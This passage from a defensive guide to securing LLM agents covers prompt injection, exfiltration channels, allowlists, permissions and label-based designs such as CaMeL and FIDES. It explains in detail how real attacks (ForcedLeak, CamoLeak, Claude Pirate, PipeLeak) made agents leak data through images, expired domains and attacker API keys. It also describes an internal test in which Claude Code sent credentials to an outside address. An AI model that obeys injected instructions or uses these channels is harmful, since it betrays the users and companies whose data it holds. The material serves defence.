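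In its default form, Progent also fails one of the five tests, because a language model writes the rules and can widen them after reading tool results, which may contain the attacker's text. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at this weakness. The attack failed, but a company that wanted a structural control would do better to fix the rules in advance.

### What probabilistic controls are good for

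People who favor classifiers and safety training reply that most attackers are not research teams. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A filter that a determined attacker can beat still reduces the number of incidents at the company.

A filter also gives warning of an attack if somebody watches its alerts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the company shuts out the attacker after ten attempts. The attacker then has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% over 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time, so the company would have to respond much faster.

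This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can buy a widely sold assistant and test wordings on their own copy, so the company might see only the final email. Attackers can also change sender addresses between tries, so that ten attempts look like unrelated messages. The argument is strongest when the system is custom-built, outsiders cannot copy it, and staff investigate blocked attempts. It justifies putting a filter in front of a structural control, but not counting the filter as part of a cut set.

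### What prevention costs

Brodt and colleagues reviewed the defences available at each stage of their promptware chain. They classed each defence as prevention, mitigation (making an attack less likely to succeed) or remediation (limiting the damage afterwards), and rated its drawbacks. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are their judgements from the literature.

| Control | Type | Loss of usability | What forces updates |
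|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Mitigation | Low | New attack patterns |
| Separate handling of instructions and data | Prevention | High | New features |
| Policy engine that restricts tools and actions | Prevention or mitigation | Low to high, depending on the policy | New capabilities |
| Sandbox for the agent's actions | Prevention | High | Little |
| User confirmation | Mitigation | Medium | Little |
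| Canary tokens (planted decoy data) | Remediation | Low | Little |

They conclude that every preventive measure significantly reduces usability. Their rating for policy engines is a partial exception, because how much usability is lost depends on what the policy forbids.

The review found no dedicated mitigation for reconnaissance by a hijacked model. It lists three each for lateral movement and for command and control, and seven for the final action. The gap at reconnaissance matters less if a structural control blocks a later step. For example, a model that finds a mail tool still can't send the bid price to a stranger if the harness blocks mail to unlisted recipients. Removing unneeded tools and files also leaves the model with less to find, although the review doesn't list this as a defence against reconnaissance.

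A control can do well in tests while making the agent less useful. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 78 papers and tested eight defences. None combined trustworthy protection, usefulness and speed. Some looked good on existing tests because they kept outside text from influencing the agent, and those tests rarely required the agent to act on what it read. For example, an assistant that ignores every email is safe from hostile ones but can't add a meeting from an invitation to the calendar. In the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

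The analyst should test each control with ordinary work as well as attacks, because staff who find a control too burdensome will ask for exceptions. Each exception may reopen an attack path.

### The assumed-compromise test

A company can learn what a successful injection could do without finding one. It can replace the model with a short script that always requests the harmful action, and leave the harness, permissions, tools and network unchanged. If the harm still happens, the company has been relying on the model to resist the injection. This test applies the NCSC's advice to assume that an injection gives the attacker the agent's tools.

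For the office assistant, the test could run as follows:

1. The company makes a copy of the deployment with a test employee's account and a fake bid file containing a unique string.
2. The script asks the harness to search for the file. It then tries each way out: an image in the answer, a fetch, and an email. Each leads to a server or mailbox that the company owns but has not put on any allowlist.
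3. The tester checks whether the string has arrived.
4. The tester switches off the relevant control and repeats the attempt. The string should now arrive. If it doesn't, the test itself is faulty and the earlier refusal proves nothing.
5. The tester switches the control back on, makes its software crash and repeats the attempt, to check that the control refuses when it fails.

The script should also save an instruction to memory and try to use it in a new session, as in path 3. If a control depends on human approval, the tester approves every request. If the control contains a model, as Progent does, a second script has to replace that model and return whatever answer helps the attacker most.

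Unlike a search for injections, the test takes little effort and gives the same result each time. It remains valid when attackers find better wordings. However, it covers only the requests that somebody thought to include. A tester who didn't know about the Teams preview service would not have tried it, and Copilot would have passed. To find such gaps, the company can run the script and then give people or an AI agent the same tools and ask them to get the string out by any route.

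### Measuring each layer

The scripted test's results don't depend on the model's behavior. To learn how much protection the model and the surrounding software each provide in normal operation, the company has to record where each attack stops.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, did this for three agent programs, each combined with five Chinese language models. A hostile outside agent tried to persuade the target to install a program that would steal data. Han planted decoy files as the data to steal and recorded all traffic between each agent and its model at a point that neither the agent nor the attacker controlled. An AI judge sorted the 900 cases into four outcomes, with a person settling any that it could not judge consistently:

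| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped on its own | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied fully, but the agent software blocked the attack | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker obtained the data | 243 | 27.0% |

The usual success rate would include only the 27%. The full table also shows that the models stopped most of the attacks that failed. In the 325 cases where the model complied fully, the surrounding software blocked 82, or about 25%, and the attacker succeeded in the rest. This is the closest published evidence to a scripted test, but Han tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes and gave the agents no graded permissions, so the 25% doesn't indicate how many attacks would be blocked if the agent were carefully restricted.

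The distinction matters when attackers improve. Imagine two assistants that each lose data in 5% of attacks. One relies entirely on its model, which complies with 5% of attacks. The other's model complies with half, but its harness blocks nine out of ten of the resulting harmful requests. If a better attacker gets both models to comply 90% of the time, the first assistant loses data in 90% of attacks, while the second loses it in 9%, provided that what the harness blocks doesn't depend on wording.

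#### Planted data in a live system

Decoys are useful after testing too. A canary token is a unique piece of fake data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a false account number in a document. The company sets an alarm to go off on any access to the document or any appearance of the number in outgoing traffic. Brodt and colleagues classify these tokens as remediation because it goes off only after something has gone wrong.

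The company should put decoys beside the real bids, where an injected search is likely to find them, but an attacker who asks for one particular file may never touch them. A model can also encode the data before sending it out, and an alarm that looks for the exact number would miss it. An alarm triggered by access to a decoy avoids this problem, though an employee's innocent search could set it off.

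### When to repeat the analysis

A control can stop working because of a change somewhere else in the system. The company should reopen the analysis before it makes any of these changes:

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Whether it can read secrets, alter records or send data out, and whether existing controls cover it |
| A new connector to a mailbox, website or database | Whether outsiders can write to it, and what confidential data it exposes |
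| A new permitted destination | Who owns it, when its domain expires, and whether it forwards requests or publishes what it receives |
| A new memory feature | Who can write to it, and which later sessions read it |
| Wider permissions or an exception for some staff | Whether a path that used to fail now works |
| A new model | How often it follows injections, and whether any control relied on its refusals |

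After each change, the analyst updates the paths, checks the cut set again and reruns the scripted test with the new feature included. The test can run automatically before every release.

The company may not hear about changes that vendors and other outsiders make, so the analysis also needs a fixed review date, and earlier reviews after an incident or a newly published attack on a similar product. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a six-phase lifecycle for agents, from specification to monitoring, deciding at each phase whether the evidence justifies continuing. They have not tested it in practice. They also sort deployments by the consequences of failure, which is a sensible way to set the interval between reviews. An agent that can release payments needs more frequent reviews than one that drafts text for a person to check.

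## Controlling where data can be sent

Someone who wants to steal a file through an agent can write the instructions and rent a server to receive the data, but the data has to cross infrastructure that the deployer or the vendor runs, such as the chat window, the mail server or the network around the harness. If the defender closes every outbound channel there, the theft fails even when the model does everything the attacker asks. Outbound channels are therefore often the clearest place to stop theft, though closing them doesn't prevent other harms, such as deletion.

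Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, though all the runs used the same prompt, so this isn't a general success rate. The model's safeguards had nothing suspicious to catch because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only controls around the model would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

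Anthropic also prefers to inspect tool results before the model processes them rather than rely on logs, because once a hostile result has led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### The channels to close

The office assistant has three ways out. An agent that runs code or edits shared documents has more, and the analyst should check for each of these:

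| Channel | How data leaves | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and links in answers | The browser requests an address that contains the data, automatically for an image and after a click for a link | Remove every unlisted address before the answer reaches the screen |
| Web fetches | The harness requests such an address | Fetch only listed addresses, or ones that were public beforehand |
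| Search queries | The query carries the data to the search provider, or to the owner of a site with its own search box | Limit which search services the agent can use, and check queries for private data |
| Domain-name lookups | The name that the agent looks up contains the data | Look up only listed names |
| Email and messaging | The harness sends the data to an outsider | Allow only listed recipients |
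| Shell commands | A program that the agent starts opens its own connection | Block the network for the whole sandbox, or force all traffic through a proxy |
| Writes to shared or public places | The agent puts the data where an outsider can read it | Limit where the agent can write, and check who can read each place |

Domain-name lookups are easy to miss because they happen before the agent connects to anything. To reach a website, a program first has to look up the site's numerical address, and that query can travel to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive a secret as part of a name under that domain, even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. A fetch tool that looks up such a name before checking its allowlist leaks the secret even when the allowlist rejects the domain.

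Shell commands, which an agent gives directly to the operating system, can use almost every other channel in the table. Controlling the network around the shell is much easier than listing the dangerous commands. Such a list is hopeless because an agent can write a new program that does the same thing as a listed command. A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic has to pass through, can apply one list of destinations to every program the agent starts.

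Writes to shared places may involve no unusual network traffic. In the support-ticket attack in MITRE's collection, the stolen details went out as a reply to a ticket. The support system was meant for such replies, so there would have been no reason to block this one at a firewall.

### Refusing by default

An allowlist blocks every destination that isn't on it, and it can also reduce how often an agent interrupts its user. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every write, command and network connection, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but has no network access by default. The agent could do more without asking, so permission requests fell by 84%.

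Each task should have its own list, because a shared list has to include everything the most demanding task needs. When the office assistant summarises mail, it needs an outside connection only to the mail server. When it researches a competitor, it needs the web but not the bid folder. If the company runs these tasks in separate sessions with separate lists and no shared memory, a hostile web page can't get at the bids.

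Permitted domains are often broader than they look. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), from a company that tests the security of AI products, goes through some common entries:

| Entry | Why people add it | How data can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| The npm registry | To install shared JavaScript packages | Anyone with a free account can publish there, so the agent could publish the data in a package that the attacker can access |
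| GitHub | To fetch code | The agent could upload the data to a public repository, and pages there can also give it further instructions |
| Google Docs | To read company documents | The same domain hosts Google Forms, so the agent could submit the data to the attacker's form |
| All of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud addresses | To reach one storage folder or machine | Any customer, including the attacker, can register an address that matches |

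The Google Forms entry lets data leave even if the company limits the agent to the kind of request that browsers use to read a page. A form can accept answers inside the address of such a request, so the agent can submit data just by opening a page.

PromptArmor advises permitting one exact address instead of a family of addresses, and only if the agent's work requires it. For packages, a company could go further and keep its own copy of the ones its programmers use, so that the agent would install from an internal server and not need the public registry. That server must not pass unknown package names on to the public registry, because a name can carry data too.

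### Checking the address itself

An allowlist works badly for an assistant meant to browse the whole web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted domain can end at the attacker's server. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

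OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records the addresses it finds on the public web. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for it in that record. If the address is there, somebody published it independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it is missing, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user before the address is opened.

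Suppose a hostile email tells the assistant to put the bid price at the end of an address on the attacker's server. The attacker may have published the server's home page, but the address with the price at the end did not exist until the model wrote it. That address therefore fails the check, and nobody has to recognise the email as an attack.

OpenAI calls this safeguard Safe Url and also applies it to navigation in its Atlas browser and to searches in Deep Research. When the software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Blocking is a structural control, but confirmation relies on the user, and the approval rate for Claude Code suggests that this is a weak safeguard. A company that copies this design for confidential work should block requests to unknown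 addresses without offering the user a choice.

OpenAI limits its claim to data that leaks through the address. A page that passes the check can still contain hostile instructions, and the agent may have other tools that can send data out.

### What products do by default

As of October 2026, vendors' defaults still differ a good deal, even between tools in the same product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, normally runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, all traffic leaving that sandbox passes through a proxy that permits only listed destinations and that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. On the Enterprise plan, network access is off by default.

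According to Anthropic's guide for business customers, the "network access" setting doesn't cover web search, web fetches, connectors to other services, or Claude's extension for the Chrome browser. An administrator who sees "no network access" still has to examine each of these separately. Web fetches run on Anthropic's servers and can reach only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which should make it hard for the model to leak a secret by putting it in an invented address. Connectors that can write to other services need a member's approval for each task unless the organisation changes a setting.

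The two documents also differ on whether the organisation's network settings govern web fetches in sessions that run on an employee's own computer. The architecture overview includes these fetches, while the guide for business customers exempts them. A company that relies on the settings to control them should run the scripted test from the previous section with a fetch to its own server.

Changes to Cowork's network settings apply only to new sessions. If an administrator cuts off network access during an attack, the compromised session keeps its old permissions, so someone must also end that session.

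| Product | Default | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, Enterprise plan | Code that the agent runs has no network access | Search, fetches, connectors and the browser extension |
| Claude Code's sandbox | No network access | Anything the user allows to run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Science | A filtering proxy permits a built-in list of domains | Domains that individual members have added |
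| ChatGPT | Loads an address automatically only if it was already public | Warnings that a user can click through, and tools that send data in other ways |
| Salesforce Agentforce Coworker (beta) | Removes web addresses from answers unless an administrator has listed them | Tools that send data without displaying an address |

Anthropic documents the sandbox controls in Claude Science, a research product, as belonging to individual members, with no organisation-wide setting. An administrator can use a configuration file on each device instead. Cursor, a coding tool, is stricter. According to a reply on its forum about version 2.5, an administrator's list replaces the built-in one entirely, so the administrator has to add back any default domain the team needs.

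The first exception an administrator adds can also undo a careful default. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to list their outside data sources and gives the Google Docs domain as an example. PromptArmor warns about this domain because it also hosts forms. Before following the example, an administrator should test whether a form address in one of the agent's answers could send data out.

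### Three permitted destinations that leaked data

EchoLeak bypassed an allowlist by using a Microsoft service that would fetch any address. Three later attacks bypassed allowlists in other ways. In each case, researchers reported the flaw and the vendor then changed the product.

#### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website where potential customers leave contact details and describe what they want. The security company Noma demonstrated an attack that hides instructions in this description (The Hacker News, 2025). When an employee asks the agent to process the new enquiry, the agent also follows the hidden instructions and retrieves sensitive customer details. It then produces an image whose address contains those details, and the employee's browser requests the image.

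The browser was supposed to load images only from listed domains. One of those domains, connected with Salesforce, had expired but was still on the list. Anyone could buy it for as little as $5 and receive whatever the browser sent there.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The company also regained control of the expired domain. Other domains on the list could expire too, so somebody has to track the renewal date of every entry.

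According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the newer control replaces every address that isn't on the trusted list with a fixed marker before an answer appears in the Salesforce web application. The browser then can't request the removed addresses, whether they were in an image, a link or the page's styling code. PromptArmor notes that this doesn't cover the agent's tool calls.

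Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* cites a later attack, PipeLeak, that used the uncovered channel. In it, custom agents sent data out by email, bypassing the trusted list. In the terms of the office assistant, Salesforce had withheld I but left X open.

#### CamoLeak

GitHub Copilot Chat answers programmers' questions about their code and can use whatever the person asking has permission to see. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found that an outsider could attach invisible instructions to a proposed code change. When a programmer asked Copilot about the proposal, it followed those instructions with the programmer's permissions, which could include access to private code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

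GitHub had been more careful than most about where its pages could send data. Its pages load images only from its own domains. If someone adds an image from elsewhere, GitHub rewrites the address so that the browser requests the image through a GitHub service called Camo, which fetches it. Each rewritten address contains a cryptographic signature, and Camo rejects any address without a valid one. A model that writes a secret into a new address can't produce the signature, so the request fails.

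The researcher got around this by having GitHub sign a set of image addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol. The addresses contained no secrets, but the hidden instructions led Copilot to display the invisible images in an order that spelled out the private text. The browser requested the images through Camo, which fetched them from the researcher's server, so the researcher could read the text from the order of the requests. In the demonstration, this recovered the description of an undisclosed software flaw from a private project.

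This leak is possible with any fixed list of addresses if an outsider can see which ones the agent requests. Choosing one address from a set of *N* can convey up to log₂ *N* bits of information. With 64 addresses, enough for most letters and digits, each request carries 6 bits. Ten addresses, one for each digit, are enough to send an attacker a seven-digit bid price in seven requests.

The same idea could in principle get around OpenAI's check. An attacker could publish ten harmless pages, wait for the index to record them, and tell the agent to load them in an order that encodes the secret. Every address would be public, and no single address would contain the secret. Limiting how many pages an agent can load automatically would slow this down, but would not protect a very short secret.

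In response, GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images by 14 August 2025. This is less convenient for users, but it is a better fix than trying to recognise suspicious sequences of images, because it prevents the browser from loading images from Camo, which the attack required.

#### Claude Cowork

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined the default network settings of the sandbox where Claude ran code. The sandbox could contact a short list of domains, mostly for installing software. The first entry was Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude. Anyone can open an account there and upload files.

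*Claude Pirate*, on Rehberger's website Embrace The Red, describes an attack through a hostile document. The document's instructions made Claude save data from the user's earlier conversations to a file, then upload the file using the attacker's API key. The key determines which account receives the upload, so the file went to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

Rehberger reported this on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its programme. Five days later it acknowledged that such reports were in scope and that closing this one had been a mistake. The flaw remained when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same route in Cowork.

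In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of property documents and adds a file found online that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. The file contains hidden instructions and the attacker's key. Claude uploads a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, and no one has to approve the upload. PromptArmor used a smaller Claude model for this attack, but in a separate test the more resistant Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records.

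Anthropic later wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy let the request through because Anthropic's API was on its list of approved destinations. Anthropic couldn't remove the API from the list because Cowork needs it to run.

The fix, which InfoQ (2026) covered in July, checks which account a request is for. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the user's own system. A new proxy inside that machine lets a request through to the API only if it carries the token issued for that session, so an upload with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. Rehberger had recommended nearly the same restriction in October, limiting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

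Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. The proxy for cloud sessions is outside the sandbox, which makes tampering harder.

#### What to ask about a permitted destination

An allowlist doesn't stop an attacker from getting data if they can own a permitted destination, have an account on it, or read what the agent sends there. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything the agent can do there. Anthropic's own entry was meant to let Cowork connect to Claude, but it also allowed uploads to any account.

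For each entry, the analyst should therefore record which of the service's functions the agent needs, whose credentials it may use, and who can see the result, along with the entry's owner and expiry date. "Anthropic's API" is too broad an entry, but a proxy can enforce "Anthropic's API, with this session's token only." If a service can't separate the functions the agent needs from those that would leak data, the company has to keep confidential files out of that session or accept that data can leak through the service.

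### Stealing a model's weights

All these attacks moved small amounts of data. Stealing a large AI model requires moving much more, because its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, fill a large disk. The thief therefore depends on sending a large volume of data, and the defender can restrict how much is sent.

The time to send *S* bytes at *r* bits a second is 8*S*/*r*, because a byte has eight bits. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. The same limit has very different effects on other secrets:

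| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| The largest single upload in Rehberger's attack | 30 megabytes | 24 seconds |
| A long text document | 300 kilobytes | A quarter of a second |
| A 20-character password | 20 bytes | 16 millionths of a second |

To make the password take nine days as well, the company would have to limit its traffic to one bit every 83 minutes.

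Such a cap needn't interfere much with normal use, because text is small. If an average answer takes 3 kilobytes, 10 megabits a second is enough for about 400 answers a second. A popular service sends far more than that in total, so the cap has to apply to the machines that hold the weights, and it has to limit the combined traffic on all routes out of them. A thief with ten routes, each capped separately at 10 megabits a second, could finish in 22 hours. Storing the weights with half as many bits per number would halve that time but somewhat reduce the quality of the stolen copy.

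The cap also delays the theft without preventing it, so it helps only if someone notices within those nine days. A thief who used a tenth of the permitted rate to avoid attention would need about three months, which would give the defender longer to find the intrusion but make the traffic harder to spot.

Anthropic announced controls of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of its own safety and security rules. Its report on those rules lists "egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing traffic, among the measures protecting model weights from non-state thieves. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) also describes the limits as a measure against theft of the entire set of weights.

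AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such statements, quotes Anthropic as expecting to reach limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it "very difficult" to take the weights before being detected. The quoted passage gives no figure for the limits in force at the time.

Limiting how much data an agent can send can help when the harm is bulk theft. The customer-service agent in MITRE's collection gave away every record in a customer database. If such a database holds one gigabyte and the agent can send only 10 kilobits a second, stealing all of it would take about nine days, while a short email would still leave within seconds. The limit would not protect any single customer's record, so the company would still need to control who can receive the agent's mail.

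## Limiting what the agent has authority to do

A hostile email could make the office assistant delete a folder, accept a meeting or change a supplier's bank details even if every outbound channel were closed. These attacks work only if the assistant has the authority to take those actions. Injected text can change the model's requests, but the attacker does not control the harness or the services behind it, and these determine which requests are carried out.

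A company can grant an agent authority in small pieces. A permission can cover one task, one customer's records, or only certain arguments (the details passed with a tool call, such as an email's recipient and text). Narrow permissions leave a hijacked model with less to misuse, but someone has to work out beforehand what the agent will legitimately need.

### Permissions for each task

The simplest measure is to leave out tools the task doesn't need. When an employee asks for a summary of new messages, the harness can start a session that has a tool for reading mail and none for sending, deleting or paying.

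The remaining tools can be narrower too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing the standard "find" command, which can also run code on the files it finds, with a tool that only searches. The paper also considers a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns. If the software limits each session to one customer's data, a customer who tricks the model still can't return somebody else's order.

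A company with a few known tasks can itself list the tools allowed for each task. For open-ended requests, some designers have a language model choose the tools before it reads any outside text. Researchers have tested this "tool filter" on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that pairs 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments with injection attacks.

In *The Same Zero* (2026), the filter stopped all 576 attacks on banking tasks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its work, compared with 86.6% without a defence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) used a different model and reports that the filter let through ten attacks on banking tasks and about twenty across the whole benchmark. A model that picks the tools can evidently remove too many or too few. The filter also can't stop an attack that uses the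 same tool as the user's task. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the payment tool stays available to the attacker.

### Credentials the model never handles

Most services require a password or access token. If it is in the model's context or in a file the agent can read, an injection can make the model send it to the attacker. The attacker can then use the service directly, bypassing any restrictions on the agent.

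The company can prevent this by keeping the secret token in the harness or a separate proxy. The model outputs a request for this week's invoices, the harness attaches the token to the request, and only the invoices come back into the context.

Even if the harness hides the token, an attacker can have the agent use it. The token should therefore carry little authority. For example, it might only let one employee's session read invoices for an hour. With an administrator's token, a hijacked agent could do as much damage as an administrator.

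### Checking each call

An agent with permission to make payments can still pay the wrong person. To prevent this, the harness can check every call and its arguments before carrying it out, using a policy such as "pay up to £500, and only to accounts the company has paid before". *AgentCap* (2026) describes such a system, which forwards a tool call only after authorising it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a good test for such checks, inserting the benchmark's malicious calls directly, as though the attacker already controlled the model. This is closer to the assumed-compromise test than Han's experiment, because the attack's success doesn't depend on persuading a model. The checks reduced the share of tasks completed in interactive use by 8.6 percentage points.

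In *The Same Zero*, checking tool-call arguments reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5%, and the agent still completed 79.7% of its tasks. All three attacks that got through changed the user's password. The harness can check an account number against a list of known payees, but it has no similar list for a new password. A banking agent that rarely needs to change passwords would be safer without a tool for changing them.

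The same tests include an account number that belongs both to the attacker and to a legitimate contact. An allowlist that includes the number lets through every injection that uses it, but one that leaves it out prevents the agent from carrying out a genuine change to the landlord's payment details. The number alone doesn't show whether the user or an attacker wanted the payment.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

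It is easier to know who wanted an action if the agent chose it before reading anything an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Which listed action the model picks, if the text is in the user's own request |
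| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before the harness runs any of them | The arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | The quarantined model's output |
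| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The search or action that the model chose earlier |

In the dual-LLM design, the privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by a name, such as "variable 1". Ordinary software replaces the name with the actual text when it carries out the tool call, so the privileged model never reads that text.

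Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule that the boss receives.

Some plans that look harmless leave an attacker much more room. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to a plan of finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. To prevent this, the plan would also need to specify the folders in advance.

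Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications on paper and ran no benchmark. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. Their designs suit those agents better because the designer can predict which actions the job requires.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, implements code-then-execute. An employee might ask a CaMeL-based assistant to "email the delivery date in Harlow's latest message to my manager", where Harlow is a supplier. The request and the company's policy are invented, but the components are CaMeL's.

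| Step | What happens | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a program to find the message, extract the date, look up the manager and send the email | The program comes from a trusted source |
| 2. Fetch | The interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the message | From an outsider; sales staff may read it |
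| 3. Quarantined reading | A second model, without tools, reads the message and returns a date | The same as the message |
| 4. Look-up | The interpreter finds the manager's address in the company directory | From a trusted source |
| 5. Policy decision | The interpreter checks that the address came from a trusted source and that the manager may read the date | Both conditions hold, so the interpreter sends the email |

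If Harlow's message contains instructions to send out the bid file, the privileged model never reads them. The quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return a value to the program. The attacker could make it return a false date, which the manager would then receive.

The labels matter more if the employee asks the assistant to "send our price list to the address in Harlow's latest message". The attacker can then get the price list by making the quarantined model return a different address. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the program still does what the employee asked. But the address has an outsider's label, so the interpreter can refuse to send a confidential file there or ask the employee first. It would treat Harlow's real address the same way, because the label records only where an address came from, not whether it is correct.

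*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls these two problems control flow and data flow. The plan fixes the control flow, meaning which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the values that go into those calls and conditions, and protecting it requires a policy on labelled data.

Labels also let the company restrict where the mail tool can send messages, less strictly than a list of recipients would. The assistant could write to any address the employee had typed and refuse addresses taken from emails or web pages.

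### How FIDES combines labels

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) also tracks labels. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. But it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. The planning model chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to earlier results.

A text made from several sources is untrusted if any of them is. Only people who may read every source may read the combined text. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

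{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The context has labels as well. In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email would make the whole context and every action the model requested afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. Before a consequential call, software can check that the call came from a trusted context and that everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

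Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about the email. An employee might ask the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if any new message requests one. A quarantined model can check the messages and answer yes or no, and FIDES can reveal only that answer to the planning model. One bit is too little to carry an injected instruction, and even a choice among eight possible actions reveals only three bits.

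The attacker can still influence the result. A hostile email can make the answer yes, and a second quarantined reading then supplies the meeting's details. If the policy allows untrusted details in calendar entries, the attacker can add a meeting of their choice.

FIDES also does not prevent an observer from inferring information from the sequence of calls. CamoLeak's sequence of image requests was a signal of this kind. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such signals because doing so would essentially rule out any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

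Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, the benchmark scored three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues reviewed the results themselves and counted none. In such reviews, they discounted calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and altered text that didn't affect the agent's actions. A company worried about false answers would have to count altered text as a successful attack.

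### The cost in completed tasks

The share of tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed, with no attack under way, varied widely:

| Environment | Tasks whose actions depend on what the agent reads | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
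| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES scored about 46 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent in both the banking and Slack environments, where many tasks require the agent to read something and act on it. In some banking tasks, for example, the agent must follow instructions in a file, and injection attacks depend on the same behavior. In the office environment, where such tasks are rare, FIDES scored 16 points lower.

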